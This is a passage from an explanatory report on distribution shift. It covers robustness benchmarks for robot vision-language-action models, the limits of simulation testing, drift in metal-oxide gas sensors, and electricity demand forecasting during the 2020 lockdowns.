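| OpenVLA-OFT, table camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
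| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

Every model did worse under every change. Moving the camera and changing the starting pose lowered scores the most. No model completed more than 66.4% of tasks with a moved camera, or more than 50.3% from a new starting pose. Most of the models with high original scores did much better with new lighting and backgrounds than with those two changes.

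The two-camera models have some protection against a moved camera. OpenVLA-OFT uses one camera that views the table and another on the robot's wrist, and Fei and colleagues moved only the table camera. With that camera moved, the version without a wrist camera completed 16.8% of tasks, compared with 59.7% for the version with both.

Fei and colleagues then discarded the variants that all or most models had solved and published the remaining 10,030 as a test set. This makes it easier to tell models apart, but a score on the set does not estimate how often a robot would fail in a real kitchen. A score on the original 14,000 variants would not do so either, because they contain equal numbers of each change, regardless of how often cameras get knocked or lamps fail in practice.

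### Equal scores, different behaviour

Some of the models had passed the original tests without learning what the tasks were meant to teach. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero. In one case, they told it to pick up the butter, and the arm picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

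Jiang and colleagues built a network that receives a task number instead of a written instruction. It has about 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, yet it scored between 92.4% and 100% on the four LIBERO suites, within one percentage point of the best published result on three of them. A model can therefore score highly on LIBERO whether or not it understands instructions, so a high score is no evidence that it does.

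Position is another shortcut. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports tests in which researchers moved the target and put a different object in its usual place. The success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, fell from 97% to 22%. A distracting object of the target's colour had little effect, with a success rate of 93%. In LIBERO's demonstrations the target usually stands in a familiar spot, so a model can score just as well by reaching for that spot as by reaching for the object.

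D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this general problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently elsewhere. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these models, so which one the developers get depends on arbitrary details of the training process.

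In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. On the usual test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the usual images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

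The drop in average accuracy is ordinary distribution shift. The spread between the copies is a separate problem, because it makes a stress test of one model a less reliable guide to the next model from the same process. If developers retrain a robot with a new seed, they need to repeat the stress tests even if its ordinary test score has not changed.

### What retraining recovered

Fei and colleagues also tried to fix the weaknesses they had found. They replayed the arm movements recorded in LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes, kept more than 20,000 successful runs, and retrained OpenVLA-OFT on them. The table compares the retrained model with the earlier all-suites version on the 10,030 published tasks.

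| Change | Before (%) | After (%) | In the new training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | yes |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | no |
| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | yes |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | yes |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | yes |
| Image quality | 78.6 | 89.3 | yes |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | extra objects only |
| All tasks | 67.9 | 79.5 | |

The camera score improved by 37 points, but the camera angles in the new training data differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. The starting pose is a better test of generalisation because the new data did not vary it, and that score improved by less than 9 points. Replaying old movements works when only the camera moves, because the correct movements stay the same, but it is of little use when the arm starts somewhere else and has to move differently.

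*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up, tested this retrained model and 16 others under 42 kinds of change. Of these, 22 are in place before the robot starts and 20 occur while it is working, such as an object moving. The retraining brought no benefit here. With changes made beforehand, the retrained model succeeded in 59.2% of runs and the earlier version in 59.3%. With changes during the run, the figures were 63.8% and 64.3%. On the two tasks from LIBERO's Goal suite, the retrained model failed every run with altered camera calibration, despite its 92.8% success rate on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus.

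Combined changes can reduce success much more than single ones. Under two of the changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the model π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% and 92.5% of runs. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would succeed in about 65% of runs with both (0.700 × 0.925), but it succeeded in only 12.5%. Four other models also fell to between 9% and 13% on this combination. There were only eight tasks, so a model would score 12.5% by always completing one and failing the other seven. This combination may make most of the tasks close to impossible for any robot, which would make the result less alarming.

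Developers have made progress since 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 80.0% on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks without training on them, slightly more than Fei and colleagues achieved by retraining. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports that another model scores 79.5% without such training and 82.3% with it. In *ΔWAM* (2026), the best model scores 87.8% overall and 96.2% from new starting poses, the change that every model failed to handle in 2025.

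Training on varied data can also improve performance on new tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* retrained π0.5 with ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, covering five kinds of change, and tested it on tasks left out of the retraining. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With altered camera calibration, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, even though the retraining had included that change.

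### Tests on real arms

*LIBERO-VPro* repeated some of its tests on a real arm, a Franka Research 3. The tests used π0.5 and LaWAM, a model that also learns to predict how a scene will change. One task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, and the other was only to move an object. The numbers are successes out of ten attempts.

| Condition | π0.5, pick and place | LaWAM, pick and place | π0.5, move | LaWAM, move |
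|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Outside camera shows only black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target hidden from the outside camera | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside camera delayed | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

The simulator had predicted most of these weaknesses, but its success rates did not always match those on the real arm. Without the outside camera, π0.5 succeeded in 43% of simulated runs but in only one of 20 on the real arm. The delayed camera ruined π0.5's performance on one real task and made no difference on the other. Ten attempts per condition are enough to show a drop from ten successes to none, but too few to measure a failure rate precisely.

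Other real-robot tests show that the effect of a change depends on the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports attempts with cameras in positions absent from the robot's training. On a headphone-stand task that needs fine alignment, a robot trained on several other camera positions succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts. The researchers' improved training method raised this to 14, and on a task with a laptop lid it succeeded in all 30.

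In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which also covers real-world tests, extra objects reduced success the most and lighting changes reduced it the least. Lighting also had a small effect on the better models in LIBERO-Plus's simulated tests.

Physical contact is harder to simulate than light. According to *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026), attempts to simulate switches, wires and sliders along with the imperfections that make them hard to handle have so far been too imprecise, too slow, or both. A robot could therefore pass every simulated test with a light switch and still fail on a real switch that sticks.

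### Ten thousand runs without a failure

Suppose a robot completes 10,000 simulated runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, or approximately e^(−10,000p). This probability drops to 5% when 10,000p is about 3, so with 95% confidence, p is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n runs without a failure. The approximation is poor when n is small. For π0.5's ten successes in ten normal attempts, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26%.

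Showing that a system meets a high safety target can take a very large number of test runs. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) uses the example of a lorry on a motorway with an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours. To show that the lorry meets this target from its driving record alone, developers would need 300 million hours of driving without a death, which is about 34,000 years. Many computers running in parallel could simulate that much driving, which is a large part of simulation's appeal.

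But the rule of three applies only to the distribution the runs came from. Suppose that 0.5% of real situations are of kinds the simulator never produces, and that the robot fails in 40% of them. Its real failure rate is then at least 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.2%, nearly seven times the limit of 0.03%. A million clean runs would lower the limit for simulated situations to 0.0003%, but the real failure rate would still be at least 0.2%.

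### Changes nobody thought to simulate

The 0.5% figure is invented, and nobody can measure the real one inside the simulator. A simulator produces only the variations its designers thought of and could build. The history of LIBERO gives some reason to think such gaps are common, because each new set of tests has revealed failures that the earlier ones could not have shown.

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 changes, including several that LIBERO-Plus lacks, such as delayed arm movements, missing readings from the robot's joints, and objects with different weight or friction. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. When arm movements were delayed by five simulation steps, the longest delay tested, every model's success rate fell by more than half.

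Chen and colleagues also found a weakness in handling language that had not shown up in LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA-OFT completed 81.5% of the tasks with reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus. When they kept the original instruction and added one distracting clause, the model's success rate fell almost to zero. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but anyone relying on the earlier result would have judged its handling of language fairly safe.

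Similarly, the wrist camera made models more robust in LIBERO-Plus, where it never moved. *RoboLab* (2026) varied the position of both cameras in a more realistic simulator and found that success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position. The models tolerated changes to the outside camera's position better.

The results for π0.5 show how much a score depends on the choice of tests. The model scores between 93% and 97% on the original LIBERO tasks.

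| Test set | Some of the changes | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Plus* | table camera, starting pose, lighting | 85.7% |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, before the run | moved objects, obstacles, altered calibration | 66.7% |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, during the run | moving objects, camera faults, brief delays | 73.8% |
| *LIBERO-VPro* | delayed or missing images, closed containers | 64.5% |
| *LIBERO-MOR* | delayed movements, missing joint readings | 62.7% |

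The LIBERO-Plus figure comes from *ΔWAM*, and the teams may have set up the model differently, so small differences between the numbers mean little. None of these numbers is the model's success rate in unfamiliar conditions in general. Chen and colleagues describe their overall score as a summary of a specified mixture of tests, in which all 22 changes count equally.

Engineers can't fill these gaps by reading the model. If a controller contains the rule "stop the arm when the grip force exceeds 20 newtons", anyone who reads it can tell that the arm will stop at 35 newtons, even if no test went that high. A vision-language-action model has no such rule for a camera knocked sideways, so engineers have to run the model to find out what it will do.

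Adding a newly discovered condition to the simulator helps with that condition, but once developers can simulate it, they can train on it, and it no longer tests how the robot handles novel inputs. The National Academies committee calls the idea of collecting novel inputs paradoxical for this reason. A high score after such training may show only that the training data was close to the test. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this on another benchmark, SimplerEnv. They trained small networks on 120 demonstrations per task, recorded in conditions very close to the test, and together the networks completed 91 of 96 runs. A model about 40 times the size of each network, with broad training on real and simulated robots, completed 92.

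Developers can keep some kinds of change out of training and use them only for testing, as Fei and colleagues in effect did with the starting pose. This gives evidence about how well a robot generalises to those changes. Extending that evidence to unforeseen changes assumes that the known ones are representative of those still to come. The committee points out that nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

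### A bound on the error in a new environment

Learning theory gives a precise account of what is missing. If a system in use mostly meets situations that its training data covered poorly, Dietterich notes, its error can be arbitrarily large. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit for the case where the distributions in training and in use differ. It concerns models that sort inputs into two classes, such as "graspable" and "not graspable":

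ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the trained model, S is the source environment (the simulator) and T is the target environment (a real kitchen). The terms are:

- **ε_T(h)** is the model's error rate in the kitchen, which the developers want to know.
- **ε_S(h)** is its error rate in the simulator. Developers can estimate it with labelled simulated data, and the simulator supplies the labels.
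- **½d(S, T)** measures how different the inputs are. Take any two models of the type in use, and compare how often they disagree in the simulator with how often they disagree in the kitchen. The term is the largest such difference over all pairs of models. Estimating it takes inputs from both environments but no labels, because it depends only on whether the models agree with each other.
- **λ** is the lowest total error, in the simulator plus in the kitchen, that any single model of this type can achieve. It is small if one model could do well in both places.

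To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In the kitchen, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most ½d(S, T) higher in the kitchen than in the simulator. In the simulator, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

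Developers cannot estimate λ without labelled data from the kitchen. Suppose the simulation and the kitchen produce identical images, but the right answer differs for 5% of them, perhaps because the real mugs have weaker handles that look the same. Then d(S, T) is zero, and comparing the images would reveal no difference. But every model must be wrong about those mugs in either the simulation or the kitchen, so λ is at least 5%. Discovering this requires trying to pick up real mugs and recording what happens.

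The bound can also be too loose to use. If two large networks agree on every simulated image and disagree on every real one, ½d(S, T) equals 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. Large networks are flexible enough to nearly do this whenever simulated images look even slightly different from real ones. The theorem also does not cover the effect of a robot's actions on its next input. It is mainly useful here for identifying what developers must assume or measure in the new environment.

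### What simulation does well

Simulation is very good at finding failures. If a failure also occurs in reality, developers have a specific scene in which to study and fix it. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a program that starts from a recording of real traffic and changes how the other vehicles move. It simulates the car's laser sensor readings, runs the driving software, and scores the outcome for collisions, traffic violations and discomfort. After many attempts, it keeps the worst case. This search raised the number of collisions by 376%. After the developers retrained the software on the original and new scenes, collisions fell to 17.7% of cases.

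A targeted search can also save a lot of computing. In another of Dietterich's examples, on detecting runways from the air, 57.2% of the situations chosen by a search algorithm led to failures, compared with 0.6% of situations drawn at random. The failure rate from the chosen situations would be far too high as an estimate for normal operation, so analysts weight each situation by P/Q, where P is its probability in normal operation and Q its probability in the search. If fog occurs in 1 in 1,000 real landings but in half of the simulated ones, each foggy failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. The corrected estimate for the runway example was 0.58%, close to the rate from random sampling. Calculating the weights requires knowing how often fog really occurs, and the weights cannot correct for a condition that the simulator never produces.

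Simulation also suits regression testing, in which developers rerun the same tests after every software update to check whether anything got worse. Chen and colleagues fixed the tasks and random seeds in advance and paired each altered run with a normal one from the same starting state, so that different models face the same situations. Developers should compare results for each kind of change, because an average can hide a loss. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the retrained OpenVLA-OFT scored nearly the same as the earlier version on average across changes made during a run, but 4.5 points lower on changes to the surroundings.

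Developers can check a simulator against recordings from real robots. *R2S-Eval* (2026) recorded people steering a real arm and replayed the same movements in simulation. If a replay failed, the study shifted the objects' estimated starting positions slightly and tried again, up to a limit. It then compared six models, with 20 real and 200 simulated attempts per task. The same three models clearly did best in both, which supports using the simulator to choose between models. However, the repeated adjustments could hide some of the simulator's errors, and recordings can validate the simulator only for the kinds of situation in which someone has already run the robot.

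## Chemical sensors that age: three years of gradual drift

The robot tests changed the scene around the machine, but a gas sensor can lose accuracy as it ages, even in a room where nothing changes. Engineers call this sensor drift.

Industry relies heavily on metal-oxide sensors, which are cheap and easy to use. Each contains a heated film whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface. One sensor responds to many gases, so developers build electronic noses, which combine several types of sensor with a classifier trained to tell gases apart by the pattern of readings.

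In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) attribute drift mostly to ageing, in which the film's surface slowly reorganises, and poisoning, in which gases or dirt bind to it, sometimes permanently. Changes in temperature, humidity and air pressure also affect the readings.

### An alarm that trips later every year

Suppose a gas alarm trips at a reading of 50, and a new sensor reads the true concentration exactly. The sensor's gain, which is the reading divided by the true concentration, then falls by one percentage point of its original value each month. After t months:

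reading = (1 − 0.01t) × true concentration

The alarm therefore trips at a true concentration of 50 / (1 − 0.01t).

| Months in use | Gain | True concentration at which the alarm trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.0 |
| 12 | 88% | 56.8 |
| 24 | 76% | 65.8 |
| 30 | 70% | 71.4 |
| 36 | 64% | 78.1 |

The gain falls at a steady rate, but the error in the trip point grows faster and faster, by 6.8 in the first year and 12.3 in the third.

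The program still meets its specification by sounding the alarm at any reading of 50 or more. But it receives only the reading, and a reading of 49 means a concentration of 49 from a new sensor and 70 from one that is 30 months old. The number 49 is ordinary and gives no sign that the sensor has aged, unlike the strange picture produced by a camera with mud on its lens. The correct response to the same reading has changed, as in concept drift, although here the distribution of readings changes too.

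Anyone who knows a sensor's gain can correct a single threshold, but a classifier is harder to correct because it depends on how the sensors' readings relate to each other. Suppose ethanol produces readings of 40 and 20 on two sensors, acetone produces 30 and 30, and the classifier labels the gas ethanol when the first reading is more than 1.5 times the second. If both sensors lose 30% of their gain, the ratios and the labels stay the same. If only the first sensor does, ethanol produces 28 and 20, a ratio of 1.4, and the classifier mislabels it as acetone.

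### Sixteen sensors over 36 months

Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, measured how much damage drift does. Over three years, they exposed the same 16 metal-oxide sensors, four each of four commercial models, to six gases (ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene). Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta (2015), in *Chemical gas sensor array dataset*, describe the procedure. For each measurement, the equipment passed dry air over the sensors for 50 seconds, then air with one of the gases for 100 seconds, then clean air for 200 seconds. Software reduced each sensor's response to eight numbers, so the classifier received 128 numbers per measurement. The dataset contains 13,910 measurements in ten batches, ordered by date.

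Classification is easy within a single batch. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) lists accuracies between 98.9% and 100% for the first nine batches under ten-fold cross-validation, in which a classifier is trained on nine tenths of a batch and tested on the remaining tenth.

Accuracy on later batches was far lower. The table shows figures from Zhang and Zhang (2015), *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems*. The first two columns of results are for a support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws boundaries between classes. The last column is for the method Vergara and colleagues proposed.

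| Test batch | Months | Measurements | Trained on batch 1 (%) | Trained on the previous batch (%) | Vergara's ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–10 | 1,244 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 61.0 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 50.9 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 18.3 | 56.4 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 28.3 | 42.5 | 69.0 |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 28.8 | 83.5 | 69.5 |
| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 20.1 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
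| 9 | 24 and 30 | 470 | 34.3 | 63.0 | 77.0 |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 65.0 |
| Average | | | 38.9 | 68.0 | 80.0 |

By month 16, the classifier trained on batch 1 was less accurate than a program that always answered "ammonia". The classifier scored 18.3% on batch 5, while such a program would have scored 32%, because 63 of the 197 measurements were of ammonia.

The decline is also uneven, partly because the batches differ in more than age. Toluene, for example, is absent from batches 3 to 5 and makes up a fifth of batch 6, which is a change in p(y). The low scores on batch 10 have a more specific cause. According to *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Two-Dimensional Classifier Ensemble*, the sensors spent the five months before that batch was collected below their operating temperature, which let contaminants bind to them irreversibly. The shift in batch 10 is therefore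 closer to a sudden change than to gradual drift.

### What the ensemble gained

Vergara and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each past batch and combined their predictions by weighted vote, with each classifier's weight proportional to its accuracy on the most recent labelled batch. An old classifier keeps its influence if it still does well on recent data, perhaps because the sensors have returned to an earlier condition.

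The ensemble averages 41 points higher than the classifier trained on batch 1, but much of this gain comes from newer data. Retraining on the previous batch gains 29 points, and the ensemble adds another 12.

Even those 12 points may reflect the choice of comparison more than the benefit of voting. Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, repeated the experiment without toluene and averaged the results over batches 3 to 10. Vergara's method scored 76.4%. An ensemble of small neural networks, weighted the same way, scored 84.0%, and a single network trained on all the earlier batches together scored 86.9%. Keeping the old data helped, but training separate classifiers and weighting their votes worked no better than training one network on the pooled data.

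All of these methods receive labelled data up to the batch before the test. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) reports that Vergara's ensemble, with labels only from batches 1 and 2, had an accuracy of 87.8% on batch 3, 29.9% on batch 8 and 39.7% on batch 10. With labels up to batch 7, it had scored 91.0% on batch 8.

Liu and Tang (2013), in *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, explain that weights based on the last labelled batch suit the next batch only if the sensors have changed little in between, and become less suitable as the gap grows. They instead fitted a curve to each classifier's best past weights and used it to forecast future ones. Accuracy still declined, but more slowly. Such a forecast assumes that drift will continue as before, which is unlikely to hold if the sensors' heaters are switched off for five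 months.

### A criticism of a related dataset

Dennler and colleagues found a serious flaw in another well-known dataset from Vergara's group. The dataset, published in 2013, contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel. The recording times in the file names show that the experimenters measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. Because the sensors drifted between blocks, their readings in clean air indicated roughly when a recording was made, and therefore which gas was about to arrive.

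The critics tested this by training a classifier on only the first tenth of a second of each recording. It identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy, 20 seconds before the equipment released any. Even after they subtracted each recording's starting value, a standard correction, accuracy was clearly better than chance five seconds into the recording, because the readings also drifted within each recording in ways that differed from block to block. The critics then selected three gases measured close together in time and the sensors least affected by drift. They again subtracted the starting value, and accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas arrived, then rose to just over 60%. The version published in 2022 lists 18 studies that used the dataset without precautions and may have overestimated their accuracy.

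This criticism does not apply directly to the three-year dataset. Fonollosa and colleagues state that its gases were injected in random order. Some caution is still reasonable, because the 2013 paper also described a random order, and the three-year dataset's public files contain processed numbers but no raw recordings, so the claim is harder to check.

If the three-year dataset did have the same flaw, it would mainly have inflated the scores of 99% to 100% within single batches. A classifier could have learned the sensors' clean-air readings from a particular week, which would not help it a year later. Part of the drop between batches would then come from losing this shortcut. The scores on later batches would still be low, and a classifier trained in the first two months still could not be trusted in the second year, but its accuracy at the start would be less certain.

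Fonollosa, one of the dataset's creators, is an author of both the 2013 paper and the critique. Dennler and colleagues praise Vergara's group for sharing the raw data and recording times, without which nobody could have found the flaw. They recommend presenting gases in random order, measuring a reference gas at short intervals, and testing on batches from a different time than the training data. In *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) published 12 months of raw data from a commercial electronic nose with 62 sensors, because they considered some older datasets outdated or poorly documented.

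### Remedies and the ground truth they need

A sensor's baseline can drift as well as its gain, so a simple model has three unknowns:

reading = gain × true concentration + offset

No program can work out all three from one reading, so every remedy needs either a new measurement of something known or an assumption in its place.

| Remedy | Fresh ground truth needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
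| Recalibrate with reference gas | a known concentration at each visit | drift between visits |
| Recalibrate beside an official monitor | weeks of the monitor's readings | conditions absent during those weeks |
| Compare redundant sensors | none | drift that the sensors share |
| Subtract an earlier reading | none | real changes that happen slowly |
| Retrain the classifier | labelled recent measurements | cost of the labels |
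| Let the classifier label new data itself | none after the initial training | its own mistakes |

To recalibrate a sensor with reference gas, a technician first passes clean air over it to find the offset. Suppose the reading is 0. The technician then applies gas at a known concentration of 40. If the sensor reads 28, its gain is 28/40 = 70%, and lowering the alarm's threshold from 50 to 35 makes it trip at a true concentration of 50 again. If the alarm must always trip by a true concentration of 55, the sensor in the example needs recalibrating every nine months. Real sensors respond less simply, so they may need several reference concentrations. Warner and colleagues note that the work is expensive because it takes a skilled operator and carefully controlled conditions.

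A classifier may need few fresh labels. Zhang and Zhang combined the data from batch 1 with 20 labelled measurements from each new batch and reached an average accuracy of 80.8%, about the same as Vergara's ensemble, which had used every label from all the earlier batches. A variant with 50 labelled measurements reached 91.9%, but 50 measurements are almost a third of batch 4. The method also chose which measurements to label after comparing all the measurements in the batch, so a user would have to collect the whole batch first. On the contaminated sensors of batch 10, even the variant with 50 labels reached only 59.5%.

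Redundant sensors can reveal that one has failed. They are less useful for detecting ageing, because sensors of the same model in the same air may age similarly and continue to agree while all read too low. In the wind tunnel, Dennler and colleagues found long-term drift in every sensor they analysed, though one model drifted much more than the others. *FLPSO-AMPS*, a design for air-quality networks, combines cross-checks between sensors with baseline checks and a learned correction. Together these reduced the average error by 15–20%, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the cross-checks.

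Subtracting an earlier reading removes slow drift without any labels. *LDAC-Net* (2026) points out that this also discards the absolute level, which helps identify the substance. The loss could be more serious for an alarm, because a leak that grows a little each day looks just like drift.

The most ambitious methods update the classifier using its own predictions. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, trained a network on labelled data from an early period and then let it adapt to one unlabelled measurement at a time. They report higher accuracy than several older methods on the three-year dataset, but the comparison uses only each method's best-performing gas. Once drift makes ethanol resemble acetone, the classifier may label ethanol as acetone and learn from the mistake. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors*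 also tried training on guessed labels and found no significant improvement. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that recalibration with labelled data is still common because it restores performance reliably.

### Recent results and installed sensors

Drift still reduces accuracy with current methods. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) held out each batch of the three-year dataset in turn and trained several classifiers on the other nine. The classifiers identified the gases they had trained on with 85% to 89% accuracy. This test is easier than real use because, for every batch except the last, the training data included measurements taken after the test batch.

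Fonollosa and colleagues used dry air at a constant flow, so their experiment also left out much of what affects installed sensors. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* followed one electronic nose from 2009 to 2017. The resistance of its sensors drifted for years before levelling off, and also rose and fell in yearly and daily cycles. A calibration made in July may therefore be wrong in January even if the sensor has hardly aged.

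Operators of outdoor networks usually calibrate cheap sensors by placing them beside an official monitor, often for about a month. *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability* (2025), a study of a sensor network in New York City, notes that such calibrations are accurate at first but can degrade over seasons or years as the weather and pollution change and the sensors wear. Recalibrating a large network can cost so much that cheap sensors lose their main advantage. Models can correct for some of these influences. *Autonomous Hazardous Gas Detection Systems*, a 2025 review, describes 54 monitors that measured four gases around Puget Sound, in the north-western United States, for nearly two years. Their calibration accounted for temperature, humidity and other pollutants.

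Some kinds of sensor drift more than others. *Validation and Correction of PM2.5 Mass Concentrations* (2026) found only small drift in two types of consumer monitor during a two-year comparison in Colorado. These monitors measure fine particles, so the result is weak evidence about drift in metal-oxide gas sensors.

Reported accuracy also depends on the measure. *Citizen Science in Air Pollution Monitoring* (2026) cites correlations of up to about 97% between government monitors and PurpleAir particle sensors, after a correction developed at more than 70 official sites in the United States. Correlation measures whether the readings of two instruments rise and fall together. A sensor that reads 30% too low at every concentration can still have a correlation of 100%, and the alarm in the example would still trip at 71.

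## Electricity forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns: sudden change and adaptation

A gas sensor drifts over months or years, but electricity demand in Europe changed within days in March 2020, when governments ordered people to stay at home. Forecasting models that had worked well for years became much less accurate.

A power grid can store only a small part of the electricity it carries, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Many power plants take hours to start, so operators have to decide in advance which ones to run. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) gives the usual forecast horizons: an hour ahead for adjusting plants already running, four to six hours for choosing which plants to start, and 12 to 24 hours for the day-ahead market.

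If demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value (50 Hz in Europe). Operators hold reserves for this, such as plants that can raise their output within seconds or minutes. If the reserves run out, operators have to shed load, which means disconnecting some customers to prevent a wider blackout. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, lists load shedding as a possible result of leaving large new customers out of short-term forecasts. Overestimating demand is usually less dangerous, but it wastes money on unneeded plants, and operators then have to turn generation down.

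### A model that had learned ordinary weeks

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured how much accuracy a generalised additive model lost during the lockdown. EDF, the main French electricity provider, uses this kind of model as its lead forecasting tool. It adds up separate effects of the weekday, the time of year, the temperature, and demand a day and a week earlier. Some of these effects are smooth curves fitted to past data. The researchers, who worked at EDF, built 48 models, one for each half-hour of the day. They trained the models on data from January 2012 to August 2019 and then left them unchanged.

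The average forecast error rose from 1.39% between September 2019 and mid-March 2020 to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, rose from 1,085 to 2,961 MW, about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. The forecasts were too high, and experts had to correct them by hand.

The calendar and the weather were normal for spring, but electricity demand had changed because offices and factories were no longer full at 8 a.m. on a cool Tuesday. Obst and colleagues found that the daily pattern of demand on every day of the week had moved towards that of a Saturday. This change in the demand associated with a given hour, weekday and temperature is an example of concept drift.

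One of the fixed model's inputs, the previous day's demand, reflected the change. This was of limited help because the model had also learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next. Suppose it had learned that demand on a Monday evening is 15% higher than on Sunday. If lockdown demand is 50 GW on Sunday and 51 GW on Monday, the model forecasts 57.5 GW for Monday. When the researchers later let the model adjust to lockdown data, the weight on the previous day's demand fell for working days, most of all for Mondays, and rose for Saturdays.

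One could also describe the problem as a missing input. If the model had included a variable for how many people had gone to work, part of the concept drift would have been covariate shift, in which only the distribution of the inputs changes. But the training data contained no lockdown, so the model would still have had to extrapolate.

### Adapting the French model

To adapt the model, the researchers kept its fitted curves and changed only how strongly each effect counts. Their state-space model has two equations:

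y(t) = θ(t) · f(x(t)) + ε(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(t)

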